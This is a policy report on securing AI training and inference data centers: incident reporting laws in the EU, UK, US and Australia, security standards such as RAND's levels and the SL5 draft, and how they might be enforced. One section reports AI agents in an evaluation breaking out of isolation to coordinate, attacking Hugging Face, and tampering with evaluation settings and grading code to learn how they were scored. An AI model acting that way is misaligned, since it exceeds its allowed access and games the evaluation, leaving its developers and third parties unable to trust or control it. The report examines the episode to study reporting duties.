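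Testing gives evidence sooner. US hospitals must run their emergency generators under load for at least 30 minutes every month. By a standard rule of thumb, about 300 starts without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that a generator's chance of failing is below 1 percent per start. At one test a month, a single generator would take 25 years to reach 300 starts, but a campus with 200 identical generators could do it in two months. However, testing generators separately cannot reveal a fault that would stop all of them at once, such as contaminated fuel in a shared tank.

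The test also has to resemble the real event. In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) recommended that grid companies test new computing sites with the computers installed and running, at full load and at no load, and with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal. A 10 percent drop is far milder than the dips in Virginia, so a site could pass the test and still disconnect after a lightning strike. Grid companies had to report on their progress, but NERC cannot penalize them for ignoring the advice.

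The most convincing test is to cut the grid supply to a whole building on purpose. Operators that serve customers dislike this because a failed test causes an outage. A training site risks much less because it can save a checkpoint first.

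## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

A company that finds tampered firmware in its data centers may have to tell the authorities within a day in the European Union and within three days in Australia. In the United States, no general federal rule yet requires a private data center to report it. Most reporting rules cover hacks but not ordinary breakdowns, although none of the best-documented large outages since 2024 was a hack.

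| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Providers of data center or cloud services | Significant incident, whatever the cause | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | National authority or response team | €10 million or 2% of turnover, or more if national law allows | In force through national laws |
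| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Data centers from 1 MW, or 10 MW for own use | Significant incident or near miss, whatever the cause | 24 and 72 hours | Ofcom, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre | £17 million or 4% of turnover in the bill as introduced | Not yet law |
| CIRCIA (US) | Companies in critical sectors | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | CISA | No set fine, but subpoenas and court action | Act passed in 2022, final rule unpublished |
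| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) | Those responsible for critical data sites | Cyber incident | 12 hours if it seriously disrupts service, otherwise 72 | Australian Signals Directorate | About A$82,500 for a company at the 2025 rate | In force |
| Form DOE-417 (US) | Utilities and grid operators | Grid disturbance or attack | 1 or 6 hours for urgent cases | Department of Energy | Civil and criminal penalties | In force |
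| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Law, effective January 1, 2027 |

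### What counts as an incident

A 2024 EU regulation defines a "significant" incident for data center providers under NIS2. Any of these is enough:

- A data center's service is completely unavailable, even briefly.
- The service is limited for more than an hour.
- Someone has compromised data linked to the service, and the provider suspects malice.
- Someone has compromised physical access to the building.

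Providers must also report an incident that could cost them more than €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. They must report the theft of their trade secrets and any malicious intrusion that could cause severe disruption. A provider with sites in several EU countries reports only to the country of its main establishment. These duties, like NIS2's other data center duties, may not apply to a training site that a company uses only for itself.

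The UK bill would cover such a site. The UK Government's *Data centres* sets the threshold at 1 MW of computing load for data centers generally and 10 MW for those that serve only their owner. Almost any AI training site would exceed both. According to the UK Government's *Incident reporting* (2025), the 24-hour notice needs only the company's name, the affected service and brief details. The 72-hour report adds what the company knows about the cause and impact. The company must then identify and notify the customers the incident probably harmed.

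The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The reporting duties will not start until the government brings in secondary legislation, which must also define a "significant" impact.

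CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, has taken longer. Congress passed it in 2022, but companies don't have to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed Congress's deadline, and a shutdown of its parent department caused further delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House budget office on October 1. The law firm alert *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* treated this as a last chance to lobby for changes. The rule was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), and had not been published by early December.

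Key details remain uncertain (Poireault, 2026, *US*). CISA's 2024 draft is the best guide to them. It would have covered more than 300,000 companies, including most large companies in 16 critical sectors. It counted any unauthorized access through a compromised supplier as a substantial incident, regardless of how much damage it caused. If the final rule keeps that wording, it will fit tampered hardware better than most of the other rules do.

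Australia's 12-hour deadline applies to cyber incidents that materially disrupt an essential service. The 72-hour deadline covers lesser incidents and attacks that are about to happen.

In the US electricity system, the utility or grid operator reports incidents, and the data center's owner normally files nothing. The utility or operator must file Form DOE-417 within one hour of an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW of load that lasts 15 minutes or more. The data center disconnections in Virginia were several times larger than 300 MW, but DOE designed the form for power cuts, and it doesn't clearly cover customers who switch to their own generators.

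The state AI laws apply to the developer of a model, wherever its computers are. California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen might have nothing to report under SB 53 until someone was hurt. The definition also includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

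New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, but with a shorter reporting deadline. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Two bad Mondays

Suppose an operator has sites in Virginia, London, Frankfurt and Sydney, each with 50 MW of computing load. It owns the buildings and the servers and rents computing power to other companies. Its main EU establishment is in Germany. The Sydney site holds government data, so Australia's law covers that site.

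At 09:00 on a Monday, head office learns that 400 BMCs, 100 at each site, are running unauthorized firmware. The servers still work, and the operator concludes at once that an intruder is responsible. On another Monday at 09:00, a pump failure shuts down one hall until 15:00. To compare the rules, suppose the pump failure could happen at any of the four sites.

The table gives all times in head office's time zone. It treats the UK bill and CISA's 2024 draft as if they were already in force.

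| Rules | Unauthorized firmware | Six-hour cooling failure |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Tuesday 09:00 and Thursday 09:00, final report within a month of the second notice | Tuesday 10:00 and Thursday 10:00, final report within a month of the second notice |
| UK bill | Tuesday 09:00 and Thursday 09:00, then a warning to affected customers | Probably Tuesday 09:00 and Thursday 09:00, then the customers |
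| CIRCIA | Thursday 09:00, and within 24 hours of any ransom payment | Nothing |
| Australia | Thursday 09:00, or Monday 21:00 if service is already seriously disrupted | Nothing |
| Form DOE-417 | Nothing from the operator | Nothing |
| State AI laws | Nothing, unless the intrusion also leads to a critical safety incident | Nothing |

Whether the firmware incident must be reported in the EU is less certain than the table suggests. Little more than one rack of GB200 servers contains a hundred BMCs, as do about eight racks of older H100 servers, and losing one rack would hardly disrupt a 50 MW site. But an intruder who reached a hundred BMCs can probably reach more over the same management network, and the rule covers intrusions *capable* of causing severe disruption. The financial test may settle the question, because scrapping one rack would exceed the €500,000 threshold if a rack costs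 $3 million (an assumed figure).

The starting time can also be disputed. The EU deadlines run from when the company has assessed the event and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred, while CIRCIA's run from when the company reasonably believes one has. If an attestation check fails and the operator needs until Wednesday at 09:00 to rule out a false alarm, its EU deadlines move to Thursday and Saturday. A slower investigation therefore gives the operator more time to report, though the EU regulation calls for a prompt assessment.

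Under current UK rules, the firmware would not be reportable until the intruder disrupted something. The UK government gives a nearly identical case as a reason for the bill. Today, an attacker can gain access and wait to use it, which security experts call pre-positioning, without regulators knowing.

The rules differ more on the cooling failure. In the EU, it counts as significant once service has been limited for an hour, so the early warning is due by 10:00 the next day. In Britain, the government included continuity of service in the reporting triggers for data centers so that they would cover failures that don't involve a computer network. The government had a precedent from July 2022, when two data centers serving a hospital trust failed in a heatwave and took down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals.

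The US and Australian cyber rules don't cover the same six-hour outage because it involved no intrusion. When a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center halted CME's trading in November 2025, CME had to tell its regulator because it is an exchange, but CyrusOne had no comparable general duty as the data center's owner.

If a hacker stopped the pump through its controller, the failure would be a cyber incident. CIRCIA would allow 72 hours to report it, and Australia would allow 12 if the stoppage materially disrupted an essential service. It may take days to discover the hack, so the outage can become reportable long after the hall is running again.

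If the operator used the sites only to train its own models, the EU data center duties would probably not apply to either incident. The UK duties would still apply because each site is above 10 MW.

### When the intruder is the company's own AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

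OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". It also disclosed another breach, this time of its own research computers. On July 19, five agents ran commands on those computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

Probably no law compelled these disclosures. SB 53 was in force, but no injuries were reported, so the only clause that might apply is the one on models that deceive their developer. That clause excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing hacking skills but presumably did not intend an attack on a real company, so the exclusion may not apply. The state would also have to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI and that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could have disagreed about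 whether OpenAI had to report the incident, though a cautious one might well have advised reporting it.

A public records request would not reveal whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The state will publish only anonymous summaries, beginning in 2027. SB 53 does not require developers to tell the public about incidents, so the published accounts went beyond its requirements.

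The EU rules may have applied more directly. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025 gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving such a model. It is unclear whether these duties covered the agents, because they apply to models on the EU market and a company may test a model before releasing it.

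Cybersecurity laws mostly require the victim to report. CIRCIA was not in force, but Hugging Face might have had to report within 72 hours under EU data protection law if the agents had reached personal data. OpenAI could hardly have kept that break-in secret anyway, because another company knew about it. But outsiders might never have noticed the commands on OpenAI's own research computers. A reporting law matters most for incidents of that kind, which SB 53 covers least clearly.

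On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit may make other developers more careful and may also make them less willing to publish.

The British government wants to use its bill to learn from such cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, its AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on October 12 that the government was considering how to get AI incidents and near misses reported and understood. A week later, the government tabled an amendment on AI cybersecurity incidents, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The wording of the secondary legislation will determine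 whether an agent's escape from its test counts as an incident if it harms nobody.

### Near misses and parts caught at the door

Most of the rules require reports only of attacks that had some effect. If an operator's inspector finds a tampered BMC in a server still in its crate, the attack has failed and those rules don't require a report, even though the finding could be very valuable to other buyers of the same model.

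CIRCIA covers incidents that *actually* jeopardize an information system, so a tampered server still in its crate would probably not qualify. NIS2 lets companies report near misses voluntarily. The UK bill comes closest to requiring a report. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) define a data center incident to include one that "could have had" a significant impact, a phrase missing from the test for other essential services such as power and water. Whether one tampered board could have had a significant impact depends on thresholds the government hasn't set, but a hundred in one delivery would be a much stronger case.

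Under US purchasing rules, federal contractors generally have one business day to report equipment from Huawei or the other companies named in Section 889 if they find that it is an essential part of a system they use for the contract. A contractor might therefore have to report a Hikvision camera that nobody has tampered with, but no equally general rule would require it to report a sabotaged server from an American brand.

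Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products or a severe incident affects a product's security. Manufacturers would probably have to report a case like AMI's BMC flaw, or malicious code inserted at the factory. They are less likely to report tampering in a truck or warehouse, because they may never hear of it.

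An easy improvement would be a duty to report confirmed tampering even when the buyer caught it in time. Limiting the duty to confirmed cases matters because an agency that was sent every innocent mismatch would soon stop reading the reports.

### Who reports when three companies share a building

At a shared site like Abilene, responsibility for a cooling failure is easy to assign because the building's owner usually runs the pumps, but responsibility for tampered firmware is harder to assign.

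The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the UK bill's requirements focus on the operator's own networks and systems. A landlord that rents out space and power might therefore have no duty to report altered firmware on a tenant's servers, even if its own technician found it. If the tenant sells cloud services, it would have to report to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, while any report from the landlord would go to Ofcom. The National Cyber Security Centre would get copies of both reports, so it could combine the information. A tenant that only develops its own models might not have to report at all, unless it also counts as the operator of the data center.

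Each company's reporting deadlines run from when that company becomes aware of the incident. If a cloud operator finds the compromised firmware on Monday and tells the model developer on Wednesday, the developer's deadlines run from Wednesday. Until then, the developer may have kept loading its weights onto compromised machines. The UK duty to warn customers doesn't prevent this delay, because it begins only after the full report, which may come three days after discovery. A tenant that needs to know sooner has to put a shorter deadline, say four hours, into its lease or cloud contract.

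The supplier that caused an incident may have no duty to report it. The UK bill lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" and put reporting duties on them through later regulations. But according to UK Parliament's notes, this applies only to suppliers that deal directly with a regulated company. A server maker could qualify, but the company that supplies its firmware, such as AMI, might not unless it also sold to data centers.

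A company filing the full UK report must state whether an incident at another regulated company caused the problem, if it knows. This should help investigators trace a failure from a tenant back to its landlord. Tracing a failure to a foreign factory will still depend on the buyer's own records.

### Are the reports worth the trouble?

Early warning is the best argument for fast deadlines. If an intruder altered BMCs at one operator, the intruder may be doing the same at others, and only an agency that hears from several of them can see the pattern. According to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026), CISA changed its voluntary reporting form in November partly to help analysts spot linked attacks.

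Without a duty to report, companies have a financial reason to stay silent. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that US companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and others later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and 3.6 percent for the withheld ones. The gap suggests that voluntary reports leave out many of the worst attacks. It doesn't prove that disclosure limits the fall in share price, because the withheld attacks were probably more serious.

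Under the UK bill, the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre may share details of an incident with other regulated companies to prevent similar ones, but not confidential information or anything that could harm an operator's security or commercial interests. They could probably name a firmware version, but not describe the victim's network. Companies that receive the warning may not pass it on without consent, which could delay it in reaching smaller sites that the rules don't cover.

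The most common complaint is duplication. A single incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements run by 22 agencies. If the UK and US rules were in force, the operator with the tampered BMCs could have to file six reports with four governments by Thursday, and the engineers working on those reports would also be trying to remove the intruder.

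CIRCIA allows one report to serve for two agencies if the agencies agree that their requirements are similar enough. The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones, according to *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026). That harmonization would not help with reports required by other countries. The short first notices in the EU and Britain are a reasonable way to reduce the burden, since an engineer can write one in minutes. Differing definitions of an incident are harder to fix, and they partly explain the interest in a common list of AI incident types.

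Companies also fear that their reports will become evidence against them. Under CIRCIA, courts may not admit the reports as evidence, regulators may not base an enforcement action on a report alone, and the public cannot obtain the reports under freedom of information law. These protections cover the reports but not the underlying facts, so a state could still bring a case like California's against OpenAI using logs, witnesses and published accounts.

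The reports could also help attackers. A database that lists which sites run which firmware, and how intruders got in, would be an excellent target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but told the plants to assume that they might have. The UK government's October proposals would limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Agencies could reduce the danger further by deleting technical details once owners have fixed the flaw.

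Direct evidence that mandatory reporting makes infrastructure safer is thin. One of the better studies covers a different kind of law, which requires companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared US states before and after they adopted such laws and found that the laws reduced identity theft from these breaches by about 6 percent on average. People who received those notices could protect themselves by watching their bank accounts, but a confidential report to a government about a BMC improves security only if the agency turns it into advice that another operator follows.

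For hidden hardware, the larger obstacle is that few owners look for it. In the earlier hypothetical case, ten sites have an implant and only 5 percent of the owners examine the right board. The chance that anyone outside learns of at least one implant is about 12 percent, and a law requiring everyone who finds an implant to report it would raise that to 22 percent. If half of the owners examined the right board, the chance would be 74 percent even without a reporting law, and 94 percent with one.

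## What would a security standard for the whole site demand, and how could it be made binding?

A standard for the whole site would cover the management network, firmware, power and cooling controls, staff, building and suppliers together, and would specify which attackers the site must be able to stop. No such standard exists yet. NIST has drafted an analysis of the computing environment, and a nonprofit task force has drafted rules for the most heavily defended sites. The US government could enforce a standard through export licenses and its own contracts, but neither applies to a company that trains models in the United States and sells nothing to the government.

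### What today's certificates check

Data center operators usually advertise two kinds of assurance. The first is an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for which an auditor checks whether the company has a working system for identifying its information risks, choosing measures against them and reviewing the results. The standard lists 93 measures, and the company may omit any if it can justify doing so. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer should check that it covers the site.

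SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm judges a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. The company describes its own controls, so two clean reports can represent very different levels of protection.

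NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, from login rules to fire protection. US agencies start from a baseline of 149, 287 or 370 of them, depending on how much harm a breach could do. Many controls contain blanks. One calls for double-door entrances, which stop an intruder from following an employee inside, but leaves their locations for the organization to choose. An overlay adjusts the catalogue to one kind of system by filling in such blanks and adding advice.

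The think tank Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares these and other common standards with the needs of a site where a single owner trains frontier models. It finds that nobody designed them for that purpose, although many of their controls still apply. The main gaps are:

- Ordinary defenses inspect traffic that enters or leaves the building. Training creates huge flows between accelerators inside it, where there is often no place to inspect them.
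- An intruder on the management network can spread across the whole cluster.
- Existing standards don't sufficiently cover the protection of checkpoints, although each one is a portable copy of the model.
- Operators may hesitate to isolate a suspect machine because of the lost computing time.
- A few companies supply most of the specialized hardware, so buyers have little power to demand changes.
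- Standards outside classified work rarely deal with the stray signals that equipment gives off.

The think tank compared documents and did not inspect sites, so its findings don't show that certified sites are insecure. An operator that had closed most of these gaps could hold the same certificate as one that had closed none.

### NIST's unfinished standard

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST started from its work on scientific supercomputers, for which it had already written an overlay, SP 800-234. That overlay takes the middle baseline of SP 800-53 and adapts 60 of its controls. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, examines how AI sites differ from supercomputers and what threats those differences create.

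Besides the firmware and hardware threats, the draft describes customers who break out of their virtual machines, and data left in a GPU's memory, where the next customer could read it. It also counts AI agents as possible insider threats, because they can act on their own inside the site.

The draft's recommendations are broad:

- Record users' queries and the model's answers at the gateway, and watch for unusual access to data and models.
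- Check every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network, an approach called zero trust.
- Use hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the processor.
- Have a person approve critical steps, such as putting a new model into service.
- Build workflows that can recover from faults without losing much work.
- Plan security and the means of checking it from the start.

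These aims are reasonable, but they set no thresholds or deadlines, so an inspector could not pass or fail a site on them. The draft is also too optimistic about confidential computing, which it says protects data even from the site's operator. The *Battering RAM* and *TEE.fail* attacks showed that someone with access to the memory slots can bypass that protection.

Most of the large outages since 2024 began in areas that the draft leaves to separate work, including staff, the site perimeter, the building, OT and the supply chain. NIST discussed these areas at a July workshop. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a framework for a full AI data center standard, a RAND standard for the middle of RAND's security scale, and an overlay for secure buildings. But NIST has not yet revised the draft or produced the security guidelines it plans to base on it.

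Private companies may ignore the final version, since NIST's guidelines are voluntary for them. The law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) suggests that the draft could still become part of federal purchasing requirements and commercial practice.

### Five levels of attacker

A standard must also specify how strong an attacker the site should withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels, each matched to a kind of attacker.

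| Level | Attacker the site should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
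| SL5 | A top-priority operation by such an agency | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold between the last two levels, so a site that reaches SL4 may still be far from SL5.

RAND asked 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, how feasible various attacks were for each kind of attacker. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The feasibility scores are rounded averages of the experts' opinions, which sometimes differed strongly. The levels are useful as a common vocabulary, but nobody has shown by experiment that an SL3 site would stop an SL3 attacker.

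They also cover only the theft of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to research ideas, which are harder to contain because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. Neither scale covers how to keep a site running after a drone strike.

### Two designs for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is an overlay on SP 800-53. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

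The draft assumes a company whose models do much of its research. The company's secure network has no connection to the outside. The weights stay in smaller enclaves within that network. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software the company has tested and signed.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defense still needs a long time to copy the model. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, for example, the thief has to copy 16 trillion bits.

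| Speed limit | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

One megabit per second is still enough for a lot of text. If a token, the unit of text that language models produce, takes 32 bits, the connection can carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 users at 50 tokens a second each.

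The limit also rules out many other data transfers. A company that trains one model across several sites has to exchange far more data than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying encrypted disks between buildings once a day, but concede that training this way may prove infeasible. A speed limit also does little to protect a small model or a research idea.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower design that RAND considers possible with today's technology. The site only runs finished models. Devices called data diodes let data pass in only one direction, and engineers prove mathematically that the critical components behave as specified. The software is fixed, and few people may enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

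The two timetables are compatible because researchers constantly need to change software and move data, while a site that answers questions with a finished model can do without most of that. Comer and Young (2026), in the RAND presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, also favor special-purpose sites, arguing that adding controls to a general-purpose site has limited benefits.

### What the levels would mean at one site

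The table below is for a hypothetical company that trains its own models on 100,000 accelerators. The second column combines the Foundation for American Innovation's advice with ordinary good practice, and the third mostly follows the SL5 draft. The dollar figures depend on assumptions explained after the table.

| Area | To stop criminals and insiders | To stop a top-priority state operation | Main cost or delay |
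|---|---|---|---|
| Management network | Separate network with strong logins | No outside connection, and two people approve sensitive commands | Slower repairs |
| Firmware updates | Approved versions only, tried on a few servers first | The same, plus tests on a sample of new accelerators | About $100,000 of computing time per update |
| OT | Vendors connect only in booked sessions | Vendors cannot connect from outside | Technicians have to travel |
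| Staff vetting | Background checks | Interviews with references, close monitoring, and nobody alone in secure areas | About $2 million a year per area |
| Physical barriers | Fence, cameras and guarded entrance | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, double-door entrances, and guards within five minutes | Years of planning |
| Stray signals | Usually nothing | Shielded rooms and racks, filtered power | Uncertain at this scale |

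The Foundation for American Innovation advises owners to treat the management network as one of their most sensitive systems. This is probably the best value in the table, because attackers have already exploited a BMC flaw reachable only through such a network.

The firmware cost is based on each update taking a server out of service for half an hour, at $2 per accelerator-hour. This cost is small for a site whose computing time is worth about $1.75 billion a year. Timing is a harder problem, because trying an update on a few servers for a week protects against a faulty or malicious update but leaves the other servers exposed to the flaw the update is meant to fix. A standard therefore needs a faster procedure for flaws that attackers are already using.

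For OT, the standard could follow the grid's security standards, which require many utilities to be able to see when a vendor is connected to their control systems and to cut the connection. A pump maker that can't log in at night because its connection has been cut may take longer to fix a fault, so the site needs staff who can run the cooling by hand.

The SL5 draft requires at least two authorized people to be present in a secure area and to escort everyone else. Keeping two people there around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten employees at 35 hours each. At an assumed $200,000 per employee, that costs $2 million a year. A site this large has frequent hardware failures, so it would probably need several such teams.

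Private companies lack the government's powers to investigate applicants, which limits their vetting however much they spend. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of trust, with the deepest checks for people who have access to the model weights, but they leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

Stray signals are the least familiar item. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, and its power consumption varies with the work it does. A spy with a sensitive receiver or a tap on the power line can sometimes use these signals to reconstruct secrets such as encryption keys. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts, says today's AI hardware is likely poorly defended against this. The usual remedy is a sealed metal enclosure and filtered power, but governments wrote the rules for such shielding for rooms that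 hold classified material, not for halls that draw hundreds of megawatts. Every cable and cooling pipe also has to pass through the shield without weakening it.

IAPS adds that including such features from the start is cheaper and sometimes necessary. An owner who might want SL5 protection in 2029 would have to reserve space and choose wall designs now. Chip makers also need years to add security features. For most sites, SL3 is the more sensible first target, since many of its measures also help against the flaws researchers have found.

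### Who could enforce it

A standard becomes binding when someone attaches it to a contract, a license or a law. The table compares the main ways to do this in the United States.

| Method | Who is reached | Who inspects | Cost of a breach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Companies that sell to agencies | Agencies or outside assessors | Lost contracts, and up to triple damages for false claims | In force, but without a whole-site AI standard |
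| Lease on federal land | Developers that build there | The agency that owns the land, if the lease allows it | Whatever the lease provides, up to termination | Depends on each lease |
| Export license | Sites abroad that use controlled US chips | Commerce Department | Lost access to chips, and a fine per violation of almost $375,000 or twice the deal's value | In force |
| Critical-infrastructure designation | The whole AI sector | Nobody, without a further law | Nothing by itself | Proposal |
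| Liability | Companies whose carelessness causes provable harm | Courts, after the event | Damages | Depends on state law and each case |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Auditors whom the companies hire | Mainly reputation | Voluntary |

### Contracts and leases

Government purchasing is the easiest place to start because agencies already require security from their suppliers. Under FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud services, outside assessors examine a provider, and the government can withdraw the provider's authorization. Section 1513 could create a similar system for the Defense Department's AI suppliers.

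Defense contracting shows why it matters who assesses compliance. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2019 audit of a sample of contractors found missing login protections and poor handling of sensitive information. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. False statements can also be expensive. In 2025, Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements.

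The federal government can also set security requirements for data centers on land it leases out. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its properties, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, for AI data centers and power plants. An order by President Biden that January had called for security requirements at AI sites on federal land, but President Trump revoked it in July. The government can still write such requirements into individual leases.

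The threat of ending a lease becomes less credible once a developer has spent billions of dollars on the site and an agency depends on its computing power. Smaller penalties, such as higher rent until the tenant fixes a fault, would be easier to believe.

### Conditions on exported chips

The United States has more power over sites abroad that want American chips. In October 2024 the Commerce Department created a validated end user program for data centers. An operator that accepted inspections and passed a review of its security and customers could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have split the program into two tiers with detailed security conditions, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

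A new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is unclear how large a role the validated end user program will now play.

The November rule mainly concerns who uses the chips. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), explains that companies could otherwise avoid limits on physical shipments by renting the same chips in a third country.

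The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Sites that share work over a network count as one.

The rule also applies if a site takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Comments on the rule close on January 19.

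Separately, the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying companies based in the United States. The department could demand a closed management network or independent inspections as a condition of each license, but the rule does not set a security standard for the building. IAPS recommends making a future standard a license condition.

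Export law can punish a supplier that ignored warning signs, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes proposed legislation that would raise the maximum fine to the greater of $1.2 million or four times the value of the deal, and extend the time the government has to bring a case from five years to ten. Neither change would help at a site in Texas whose chips never leave the country.

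### Designation and lawsuits

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as a critical-infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. The proposal covers model developers, data centers and specialized hardware (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes the main benefit as access to federal services and tools.

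Designation would give companies a clear contact in government, but would not require them to take any security measures. Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 and still needed a bill to impose duties on them. Other agencies, including the Commerce Department, already have large roles in AI policy and might resist CISA's leadership.

Liability applies even to companies that do no business with the government. A court could use a published standard to help decide whether an owner had taken reasonable care, and insurers could use it to set premiums. California's suit against OpenAI over the July attack may test how far a developer's responsibility extends. But a lawsuit requires a victim who can prove what happened. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and uses it secretly, the people it harms may never learn where the model came from.

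### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

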